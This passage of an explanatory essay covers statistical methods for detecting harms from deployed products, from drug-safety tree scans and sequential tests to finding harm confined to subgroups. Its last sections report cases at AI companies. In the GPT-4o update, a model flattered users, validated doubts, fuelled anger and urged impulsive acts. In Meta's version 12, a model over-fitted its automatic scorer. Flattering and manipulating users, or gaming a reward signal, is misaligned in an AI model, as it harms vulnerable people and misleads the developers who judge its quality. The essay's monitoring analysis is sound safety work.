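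When the researchers added diagnoses from ordinary doctor's visits, they also found an excess of genital infections, but not of bone fractures or amputations, which a clinical trial had identified as possible harms. Fralick and colleagues suggest that those risks may affect mainly older and sicker patients, who were scarce in their data. They also warn that the scan can miss side effects that lack a specific diagnosis code, such as light-headedness. They already knew the drug's side effects when they ran the scan, so it only tested the method.

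A strict threshold does not protect a scan from confounding. Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, scanned records of about 3.4 million members of nine American health plans for harms from four drugs. They compared periods when people were taking a drug with periods when people were not, adjusting only for age, sex and health plan. TreeScan produced 71 signals, and most were either known reactions or probably confounding. For example, people taking the diabetes drug pioglitazone had 185 eye disorders when 73 were expected (p = 0.00001), but diabetes itself damages the eyes. An A/B test would not produce this kind of false signal because it assigns people at random.

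Brown and colleagues also tried the *Gamma Poisson Shrinker*, which pulls extreme ratios towards the average when they rest on few events. For example, two cases of a pancreatic disorder among users of an antifungal drug were about 37 times the expected number, and the shrinker reduced that ratio to about 4. It flagged 48 of TreeScan's 71 signals and no others. There were fewer than 71 separate findings, though, because cataracts, glaucoma, eye disorders and the larger category that contains them counted as four signals.

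It's hard to tell from real records which method is better, because nobody has a complete list of a drug's true effects. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2020) therefore used simulated reports about 500 drugs and 300 adverse events. When no drug had any effect, TreeScan raised a false alarm in about 5% of the simulated datasets, as intended, while the reporting odds ratio (a common measure explained in "Reports of harm, and who holds the counts needed to read them") raised at least one in nearly all of them. But TreeScan also missed more real effects. In one setting, it found 44% of them, and 99% of its signals were real. The odds ratio found 66%, but only half of its signals were real. When the effects were weaker, TreeScan found 11%. Park and colleagues recommend using several methods together.

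Haguinet and colleagues tested tree scans on two randomised trials of a shingles vaccine, a setting closer to an A/B test that an AI company could run. About 15,500 people received the vaccine and as many received a placebo. The vaccine's safety information lists 72 reactions. After the first dose, a tree scan comparing the two groups found 14 of them, as did ordinary tests with the Bonferroni correction. Tests controlling the false discovery rate found 15. The tree had little advantage over a list in this case because its broad categories rarely produced a correct signal unless a narrower category inside them did too.

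The false discovery approach had a weakness, however. When the researchers shuffled the groups so that no real difference remained, it almost always produced at least one false signal once they set its limit at 15% or higher. In theory this should have happened about 15% of the time at that limit. The likely reason is that its p-values relied on an approximation that works badly for rare events. The tree scan kept false alarms below its limit. (Haguinet and colleagues all work for GSK, which makes the vaccine.)

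There is little evidence so far that scans find harms nobody knew about. The US Food and Drug Administration has run several through Sentinel, its system for monitoring drugs in insurance and medical records. Sentinel Initiative's *Signal Identification Studies in Sentinel* describes one that compared the diabetes drug Ozempic with sitagliptin on about 83,000 outcomes in more than 118,000 matched pairs of patients. The alerts included nausea, constipation and obesity, the last presumably because doctors also prescribe Ozempic for weight loss, and none needed follow-up. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other Sentinel scans also led to no new signals. In a European pilot, reviewers went through about 500 statistical signals from British medical records and found no new adverse reactions.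 Of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals between 1986 and 2019, only 2.9% came from this kind of population data, and most of the studies behind those were checking a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere.

Li and colleagues are more positive. They reviewed 44 TreeScan studies and report that some of the vaccine studies found new signals, though they stress that a signal is a hypothesis and that studies with negative results may have gone unpublished. Results from drug studies may also understate how useful scans could be for AI. By the time a drug reaches the market, trials have produced a list of its common side effects, and doctors know how to report others. A new chatbot usually launches without such a list or an established way to report harms, so a first scan would have more to find.

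### The price of not naming the harm

A company that searches 1,000 outcomes needs more users than one that tests a single named harm, and more of those users will suffer the harm before the company detects it. We can calculate how many. For a rare event with rates p₁ and p₂ in two equal arms, the number of users needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ depends on the p-value threshold and is 1.960 for a two-sided threshold of 0.05. The value of z₂ depends on the *power*, the probability of detecting the difference if it is real, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

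Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users of version A and 2 in 10,000 users of version B. The second part of the formula is then 0.0003/0.0001², or 30,000. For a single named outcome, (1.960 + 0.842)² is about 7.85, so each arm needs about 235,000 users. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 outcomes, z₁ rises to 4.056 and each arm needs about 720,000. Version B causes one extra harm per 10,000 users, which gives the last column of this table:

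| Outcomes tested | Threshold | Users per arm | Extra harms in arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 235,000 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 720,000 | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 1,190,000 | 119 |

Not naming the harm therefore triples the number of people hurt before the comparison is large enough. That is a serious increase, but the number grows slowly as more outcomes are added. Going from a thousand outcomes to a million raises it by only about two-thirds. A company that has already given up on naming the harm loses fairly little by recording many outcomes.

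The number of extra harms before detection depends on how much B raises the risk, not on how rare the harm is. If B doubles a risk of 1 in a million, the company needs 100 times as many users, but each is 100 times less likely to be hurt, so the extra harms are again about 24 for a named outcome and 72 for a search of 1,000 outcomes. If B raises the risk by only 10%, the figures are about 165 and 500. Small increases in common harms therefore cause the most extra harm before they are detected, and they may also be the hardest for users or doctors to notice.

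The formula also helps explain why so many of the vaccine's reactions went undetected. With about 15,500 people in each arm, even a test of one named outcome has 80% power to detect a doubling only if the original rate is at least 15 per 10,000, and many of the listed reactions are probably rarer than that.

A company can test for harms it predicted and search for ones it didn't in the same experiment. Suppose it has 10 harms it particularly fears and 1,000 other outcomes on record. It can allot half of its 5% false-alarm allowance to each group. For a named harm, the threshold is then 0.025/10, and detecting the doubling takes about 450,000 users per arm instead of 720,000. For the other outcomes, the threshold is 0.025/1,000, and the requirement rises only to about 770,000. Even a rough guess about what might go wrong therefore helps a lot, and a bad guess adds few users to the requirement.

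All these figures are for a company that looks at the data once, at the end. Looking repeatedly requires a further adjustment, which "Checking results continuously and finding harm confined to a few users" covers.

### When nothing has happened yet

Often a company will see no cases of a harm, but this doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases among n users is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. The *rule of three* is that after no cases in n users, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

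A trial in which none of 1,000 people came to serious harm is compatible with a rate of 3 per 1,000, which could mean 300,000 cases if 100 million people use the system. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 users without a single event. If it wants to be 95% sure about 1,000 such outcomes at once, the 3 in these calculations becomes about 10.

This method can't deal with one-off catastrophes, because a comparison needs events that happen many times, to some people and not to others. Suppose the worry is that an AI system will help someone start a pandemic or bring down a national power grid. The sample size is then the number of years, or of separate societies, in which the system has been available, rather than the number of users. After two years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 catastrophes a year, which is too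 high to be useful. Users of both versions would also lose power together, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the harm. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be no chance to use what anyone had learned. Investigators can count near misses, such as dangerous instructions that a system gave out and nobody followed, but they have to decide in advance that these could lead to something worse, so catastrophes still have to be predicted.

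### Does somebody have to be harmed first?

For ordinary harms, the obvious objection is that 72 extra people suffer before the company knows anything is wrong. Comparing deployments doesn't justify skipping pre-release tests that could have prevented those harms.

But comparison is meant for the harms that such testing misses. Those harms will happen whether or not anyone compares outcomes, and comparing them can end the harms sooner. If 10 million people use version B and nobody notices the doubled risk, about 1,000 extra people will be harmed, compared with 72 in an experiment that searches 1,000 outcomes and then stops. This argument seems right to me, but it depends on the company withdrawing B when the signal holds up and on the harm appearing soon. Fralick and colleagues followed patients for about 19 weeks on average. A harm that takes five years to appear would have reached everybody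 by the time a comparison found it.

How much time a comparison saves also depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot did something bizarre that had never happened before, a handful of users would probably report it before any statistical test had enough data. Individual reports are less likely to reveal that a common problem has doubled. Norén and colleagues suggest that population data may be most useful for events such as heart attacks, which are so common anyway that it's hard to blame a particular drug for any one of them. A single case of depression or job loss is similarly hard to blame on a chatbot.

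The company can also reduce the number of people hurt by giving the new version to a small share of users first. Suppose it searches 1,000 outcomes for the same doubled risk. If 1% of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, the company needs about 480,000 people on the new version to detect the risk, and the new version harms about 48 extra people. If 99% get the new version, the company needs about 24 million people on it, and it harms about 2,400 extra people, 50 times as many. But the 1% release requires about 48 million users in total, so only the largest companies could use it for a risk this rare. Smaller ones would have to pool their records or settle for detecting larger effects.

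### Somebody has to choose the outcomes

Drug researchers can search for harms without naming one in advance because existing lists of diagnoses cover nearly everything that can go wrong with a human body. Fralick and colleagues built their tree from the *International Classification of Diseases*, a standard system of diagnosis codes with five levels in the edition they used. Of the 44 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 33 used some edition of it. Doctors and hospitals enter these codes for every patient, for purposes such as billing, so the records exist before anyone suspects a drug. They also take much the same form whichever drug a patient takes.

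AI companies have nothing comparable. A chatbot log contains conversations, ratings and subscription payments, but not the user's divorce, exam results or hospital admission. If researchers could link users to their medical records, with their consent, they could use the medical tree for health outcomes. For debts, friendships, schoolwork or political beliefs, somebody has to decide what counts as an outcome and arrange to measure it in every arm. That decision is a weak form of prediction, because someone has to think friendships are worth tracking before recording how often people see their friends, even without a theory that chatbots cause isolation.

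Even in medicine, researchers exclude some harms when they choose which outcomes to put in the tree. Fralick and colleagues removed cancers, pregnancy complications and birth defects because these were unlikely to be sudden reactions to a drug. Brown and colleagues also removed injuries and poisonings, and acknowledge that they could not have found any of the harms they left out. A missing record can also be mistaken for the absence of harm. Park and Jung (2022), in *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data*, point out that a count of zero in a safety database may mean that an event did not happen, could not happen, or happened but went unreported. They developed a version of TreeScan that estimates the proportion of zeros of the last two kinds. If an AI system had no way to report distress, every count of distress would be zero, and no statistical adjustment could recover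 the missing cases.

A good guess about what causes a harm also helps in designing the tree. Haguinet and colleagues note that the standard medical hierarchy may scatter events with similar mechanisms, such as immune reactions, across different branches. An AI tree could easily have the same fault. Suppose a chatbot makes some people dependent on it, who then miss work, cancel plans and overspend. If the tree has these under employment, social life and money, each may be too rare to produce a signal. Someone who suspected dependence would have put them on one branch, where their numbers would add up as the sleep problems did.

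One way around this is to build the tree from the data. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (2025) describes how health officials in New York City did this with infections. They scanned a family tree of virus and bacteria samples, built from genetic similarity, for branches that were suddenly growing. An AI company could likewise group conversations by similarity and look for groups that are more common with one version than another. The company wouldn't need to draw up a list of topics, but the search would still cover only what people typed. The company would have to ask users to find out whether they had lost their jobs or stopped seeing their friends.

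## Checking results continuously and finding harm confined to a few users

A company that surveys its users about their jobs and friends will want to read the answers before the experiment ends, because if the new version of its chatbot is hurting people, each extra day hurts more of them. But the sample sizes calculated so far assume that the company analyzes the data only once, and an ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable if the company repeats it as answers come in.

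### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose two versions are equally safe, and the company tests for a difference at the 5% level ten times, each time after adding another tenth of the planned data. If each test used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Because these tests share most of their data, their results tend to be similar, and the chance is about 19%, nearly four times the rate the company meant to accept.

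The more often a company checks its results, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it tests after every new user and never stops, it will eventually find a "difference" between two identical products. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 experiments with identical arms and tested after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. One standard test raised a false alarm in 64 of the experiments and another in 57. All three researchers worked at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeat such tests hoping to catch faults early.

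One remedy, called a *group sequential test*, is to plan a few checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. Clinical trials often use it, and so does Spotify, according to its article *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. It works well when data arrive in batches, but a company has to set the sample size for each check beforehand and can't extend the experiment past the last check if the result is unclear.

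### A test that anyone can check at any time

A *sequential test* in the stricter sense keeps its false-alarm rate within the limit however often people check the results. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek (2020) derive one for counts of events, such as crashes or complaints. In the simplest case, the old and new versions get equal traffic. If they are equally safe, the next event is equally likely to come from either version. If the new version is more dangerous, the next event comes from it with some probability θ above one half.

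Say n events have happened, k of them in the new arm. For any particular θ, the likelihood ratio compares how well θ and one half explain this sequence:

θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (1/2)ⁿ

Nobody knows θ, so the test averages the ratio over every value from 0 to 1. The average works out to

R = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of n. The company recalculates R after each event and raises an alarm if it ever reaches 20. After 20 events, the possibilities include:

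| Events in new arm, out of 20 | R | p-value of an ordinary test, used once |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.3 | 0.115 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.012 |
| 17 | 43.8 | 0.003 |

The sequential test needs 17 events in the new arm, compared with 15 for an ordinary test, because it allows the results to be checked at any time.

R behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on which arm each event will come from, which explains why the threshold is 20. R is multiplied by 2(k + 1)/(n + 2) if the next event comes from the new arm, and by 2(n − k + 1)/(n + 2) if it comes from the old arm. When the versions are equally safe, the next event is equally likely to come from either arm, and the two multipliers average 1. This makes the game fair, so a gambler who quits on reaching $20 still ends with $1 on average. If more than 5% of gamblers reached $20, the average would be above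 0.05 × $20 = $1, because nobody's money can fall below zero. So at most 5% ever reach $20, however long they play. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

The sequential test gives the most protection when the harm is large. The previous section's single planned test for a doubled risk needed 235,000 users per arm. If the new version instead raises the risk tenfold, from 1 to 10 per 10,000, a company that waits for the planned end will have harmed about 210 extra people. The sequential test would typically raise an alarm after about a dozen events, 11 of them in the new arm. If the risk only doubles, the alarm typically takes about 90 events, split 60 to 30. That is about 30 extra people harmed, close to the 24 under the single planned test. Testing 1,000 outcomes at once ("Searching thousands of outcomes for a harm nobody named") raises the alarm threshold to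 20,000 and the number of events needed to detect a doubled risk from about 90 to about 220.

This test uses only the arm each event came from, so a busy evening that doubles the events in both arms doesn't affect it. A company that cares only whether the new version is worse can average over values of θ above one half. This nearly doubles R, so 16 events out of 20 from the new arm are enough. If the new version gets 5% of the traffic, 0.05 replaces one half in the formula, and R reaches 35 if two of the first three events come from the new arm.

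The coin tosses have to be independent, though. If one distressed user sends a dozen complaints, they amount to a single toss. Counting each person once largely solves this problem for rare events.

Lindon and Malek also use the test to check the random assignment, by counting users instead of harms. If a company assigns half its users to each version but finds noticeably fewer in one arm's data, something has gone wrong in the assignment or the data processing. They cite an experiment in which a data-cleaning step removed people from the treatment arm, and the chance of removal depended on their outcomes. A fault like that can remove harmed users from the data.

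### Staged releases at Netflix

Software companies commonly give a new version to a small group of users and watch for trouble before releasing it to everyone. Engineers call this a *canary test*, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Netflix randomly chooses which users get the new version and gives a control group a copy of the old one.

Lindon and colleagues describe two faults that sequential tests caught at Netflix. One made programmes slower to start. Netflix monitors play delay, the time between pressing play and seeing the picture, and the test reached significance at the 1% level after about 65 seconds. The other stopped programmes from playing at all on several kinds of device. Netflix also counts successful starts, and the new version produced few enough to trigger the alarm in about 11 seconds. The older tests, designed to check results only once, would have taken 30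 minutes or more to find either fault. Lindon and Malek report that a test at a streaming company detected a bug affecting about 60% of devices in under a second.

Counting successful starts can help detect harms that nobody predicted. An error count includes only the errors that programmers thought to log, while a fall in successful starts can reveal any fault that stops a programme from playing, including one that produces no error message. An AI company could similarly count good events that many different harms would reduce, such as students passing a course or patients keeping their appointments.

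Continuous checking doesn't always give answers in seconds. Netflix gets them that fast because huge numbers of people press play every minute and a failed start shows up immediately. A company counting hospital admissions might wait weeks for its first dozen events. More precise measurement can shorten the wait somewhat. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*, Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) adjusted Netflix's results for how each device had performed before the update, since a slow device tends to stay slow. This halved the number of observations the tests needed, on average. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* develops a related method for support calls and crashes, which also gives a continuously updated range for how many more events one version causes than the other.

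### Sequential tests on AI systems

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the gambler's argument to two versions of a language model. Both versions answer each prompt, and a program scores the two replies from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network trained on the earlier scores bets on how the next ones will differ. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the alarm threshold is again 20.

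The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and made ten altered copies of each. With Meta's Llama 3, the test detected even the copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 prompts. When they compared the original models with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Richter and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and its toxicity rose. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Nobody would have picked those tasks as dangerous, but the comparison found the problem because they had chosen to measure toxicity. They say the test isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off, and that nobody yet has a good way to score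 some important behaviours, including deception. The test compares replies to a set of prompts, so it can't show whether either version harms its users.

Other researchers have used the same mathematics for other purposes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies the threshold within a single answer, to flag it if it is probably going wrong while the model is still producing it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies sequential tests to harm reports (see "Reports of harm, and who holds the counts needed to read them"). *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that alarms of this kind should be a central tool for monitoring deployed models.

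Advice to developers is often looser. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic, watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back at once if satisfaction declines. Followed literally, this rule would roll back about half of all harmless changes, since even identical versions rarely get exactly the same score. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) says researchers have given little formal attention to staged releases of AI models whose data are changing. A model retrained on last month's data may have learned from whatever went wrong that month, so the new version can have the same fault the company wanted to fix.

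Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They want tests with guaranteed error rates to become standard for AI that makes diagnoses and predictions. They also warn that average performance can hide a decline among particular groups of patients, and a sequential test that checks only the average will not reveal it.

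### When the average improves and some users are harmed

Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the well-being of 99% of its users by 1 point and lowers that of the other 1% by 20 points. The average change is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.79

A company that tested only averages would conclude that the new version was an improvement, and a larger experiment would only make the company more confident. With 10 million users, 100,000 of them would be 20 points worse off.

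Comparing *quantiles* can reveal this. The company ranks the users in each arm by their scores and compares people at the same rank, such as the middle person or the person with 0.5% of users below them. Suppose scores under the old version are spread evenly from 40 to 60, and the harmed users are a random 1%. Under the new version, the middle score rises from 50 to about 50.9, but the score with 0.5% of users below it falls from 40.1 to 30.

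Netflix tests for differences anywhere in the distribution because two versions can have the same average play delay while one produces more very long waits. Those waits matter most to people whose connections are already slow. In the play-delay case, the median delay rose by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds, while the 75th percentile rose by between 51 and 635 milliseconds.

Testing every point of the distribution takes a lot of data. By Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian's formulas, the harm to 1% of users would be detectable after about 88,000 users per arm with a single test at the 5% level, or about 330,000 with continuous checking. If the company had instead decided beforehand to count everyone who scores below 40, it would need about 800 users in the new arm. Eight of them would score that low, compared with none in the old arm, and R would reach 28. The company would have to decide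 which scores were alarming, but it wouldn't have to predict how the chatbot affects people.

Quantiles also fail when the harmed users end up among people who were already doing badly. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who dropped from 60 to 40 would look like the thousands who were already at 40. Suppose 10% of users are severely lonely under each version. They could be the same people both times, or the new version could have helped one group and made another severely lonely. The share it harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and even a very large trial couldn't narrow that range from the totals alone. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) points out that the problem can persist within a subgroup, because a drug that helps the subgroup on average may still harm some of its members.

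### Stopping when only an unknown group is harmed

To do better, the company has to know something about who the harmed users are. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, give the example of a drug that harms only elderly patients, who make up 10% of a trial with 2,000 participants. The harm is large, equal to one standard deviation of the outcome. In their simulations, a common group sequential test with one interim check halfway through stopped the trial less than 20% of the time.

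Halfway through, each arm has 500 people. Only the elderly, a tenth of them, are affected, so the average harm is 0.1 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.063. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, and the test requires 2.37. Among the elderly alone, each arm has only 50 people, but the average harm is 1.0 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.2, or 5 standard errors. If everyone else is unaffected, testing only the harmed group takes a tenth as many participants when that group is 10% of users, and a hundredth as many when it is 1%.

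The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance that the elderly are the group to test. CLASH, the method that Adam and colleagues propose, looks for the group in the data each time the investigators check the results. It has two stages:

1. A machine-learning model estimates how much the treatment affects each participant, given recorded traits such as age or region. It leaves out that participant's own result, because otherwise people who did badly by chance would look like a harmed group. The method turns each estimate into a probability that the treatment harms the person by more than some minimum amount. If the minimum is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.1, an estimated harm of 0.3 gives a probability of 98%, and an estimated benefit of 0.1 gives 2%.
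2. The investigators run whichever stopping test they prefer, but weight each participant by that probability. People who resemble the harmed group count almost fully, and the others hardly count.

Adam and colleagues simulated trials with 4,000 participants, three checks and a harmed group making up 12.5% of participants. CLASH stopped the harmful trials more often than both ordinary tests and SUBTLE, an earlier method for the same problem. When the harm was large, CLASH did as well as a test that was given the harmed group from the start. It did not stop harmless trials more often than the alternatives.

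They also applied CLASH to a real A/B test from 2022, in which a technology company gave a software update to about half of 500,000 users and recorded a measure of bad experiences. The update made things much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three, and better in two. With a check after every 20,000 users, CLASH stopped the experiment at 40,000, the ordinary test at 60,000 and SUBTLE at 80,000. A test using only data from the worst region also stopped at 40,000. CLASH stopped only one check earlier than the ordinary test, presumably because harm in four regions was enough to move the average too. Its advantage should be larger when the rest of the users benefit.

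After an alarm, the company could withdraw the update everywhere or only in the regions where it does harm. It could also continue if the benefits outweigh the harm, as a hospital might continue a trial of a drug that causes headaches but cures cancer. Stopping in one region upsets the balance between the arms, so the final analysis has to reweight the remaining users.

A related method searches for groups that an AI system serves badly, without anyone listing the groups first. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), an auditor repeatedly picks a kind of question that looks weak, scores an answer and bets that the average score for that kind is below a chosen threshold. The auditor can change targets at any time, and Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false alarm. Some audits reached a conclusion after only 20 scored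 answers. If the auditor finds nothing, that result applies only to that auditor's search, unless the search was thorough enough to find any weak group eventually.

Zhou and colleagues' method requires people to choose a score, a pass mark and a minimum group size, and CLASH requires them to choose an outcome as a measure of harm. CLASH performed poorly in simulations with only 200 participants. It also performed poorly with 500 recorded traits, because it is easy to find a misleading pattern among that many. Detecting harm to 1% of participants would require a far larger experiment than detecting harm to the 12.5% in the main simulations.

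Above all, the recorded traits have to distinguish the people who are harmed from everyone else. In the software test, the harm varied by region, and the company had recorded regions. Suppose a chatbot harms people with a history of psychosis, and the company has never asked users about that history. If those users are spread evenly across ages, regions and devices, CLASH gives them the same weights as everyone else. The company could add a question about mental health, but it would first have to suspect that mental health affected who was harmed.

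## Live experiments run by AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI used an A/B test to help choose an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users liked the winning version, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it because it flattered people and encouraged them in bad ideas. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also covers it and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

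### The GPT-4o update

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, which made the model more likely to write the kind of replies that earn a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the chatbot and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to a small number of users and compared the versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and how they used the chatbot. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day when using it.

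HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model to see whether anything seems wrong. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with its praise. OpenAI says that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions.

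The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

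OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the previous version. A test comparing HH with GG therefore could not have revealed the harm that both versions did.

The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how many crises HH or GG caused, because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, and the count has no comparison group.

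### Why the A/B test favoured a harmful version

The test probably showed correctly that people given HH liked its replies more and returned more often. But none of the outcomes OpenAI recorded would have got worse if HH was harming people, and some would have improved. People enjoy flattery, and a man who thinks he is uncovering the secrets of the universe may talk to his chatbot for hours.

This is worse than having no relevant data, because a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the harmful version. The thumbs ratings were also a weak measure because OpenAI had used them both to train the model and to judge it, so a good score partly showed that the training had worked.

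OpenAI had more than enough users to find a serious harm. After August 2025, its safety staff examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled this rate to 0.14%, a test of that one outcome would need about 34,000 users in each arm, and a search through 1,000 outcomes would need about 103,000, by the formula in "Searching thousands of outcomes for a harm nobody named". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then. But in the spring, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

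A researcher had described the risk of sycophancy in 2021, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI itself had listed it as something ChatGPT should avoid. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The predictions didn't help, because nobody made sycophancy an outcome in the A/B test. Even a company that had never heard of sycophancy might have found the problem by asking people in both arms how they were sleeping and whether they had made any big decisions lately.

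OpenAI worked out a likely mechanism only afterwards. Each training change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A factorial design is good at finding this kind of interaction. But if OpenAI had run one and recorded only ratings and usage, the combination would have looked successful.

The testers' judgment was more accurate than the numbers in this case, which is some reason to trust testers more. But OpenAI gives no figures on how often a vibe check raises doubts about an update that turns out to be fine.

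OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in early A/B tests by August 2025. It also describes a component that chooses which model answers each question, which OpenAI keeps training on signals that include users' preferences. In October, OpenAI compared two versions of its default model on new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Those tests score replies but don't track what happens to users, and they cover harms that were already notorious, so they would not necessarily reveal new ones.

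The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but a count of returning users also includes people who can't stop using it.

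### What companies measure now

Meta has described its tests in more detail than OpenAI. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions and released eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. For each, it typically gave 10% of traffic the new version and another 10% the current one, and compared the two groups for seven days.

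They judged success by two measures. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of the week's periods in which a person used the characters. If the periods are days, someone who chatted on three of the seven scores 3/7. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all:

depth = Σ Sᵢ / (number of people with Sᵢ > 0)

where Sᵢ is person i's total engagement over the week. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

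Depth can be misleading even as a measure of engagement, because it leaves out anyone who stays away. Suppose 10 people chat for 60 minutes a week and another 10 chat for 10 minutes. Depth is 35 minutes. If a new version drives away five of the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 43 minutes, a gain of 24%. Breadth would fall, so looking at both measures guards against this mistake. But neither distinguishes pleasure from compulsion. A 9% gain in depth could mean that everyone chats 9% longer, or that one user in 100 chats ten times as long. (For more on averages that hide harm, see "Checking results continuously and finding harm confined to a few users".)

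Meta checked for safety by screening characters, prompts and replies with automatic classifiers, and by having staff try to provoke each new model into misbehaving before its release. These checks test for kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. The live comparison could have caught other kinds, but Nie and colleagues report only engagement results from it.

Meta learned from OpenAI's mistake. It noticed that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often saying something flattering. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to flatter, so Meta used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples. This sensible precaution changes how Meta trains its models, but not what it measures in its A/B tests.

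Engagement metrics can reveal some faults. Before version 12 went live, Meta's automatic scoring model rated the new version's replies higher about 71% of the time on conversations from real users, far more than usual. But in the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had trained version 12 too heavily to score well on the automatic model, and found that it used too many emojis. A live comparison will probably reveal faults that bore or annoy people, much as Netflix finds faults by counting programmes that start successfully.

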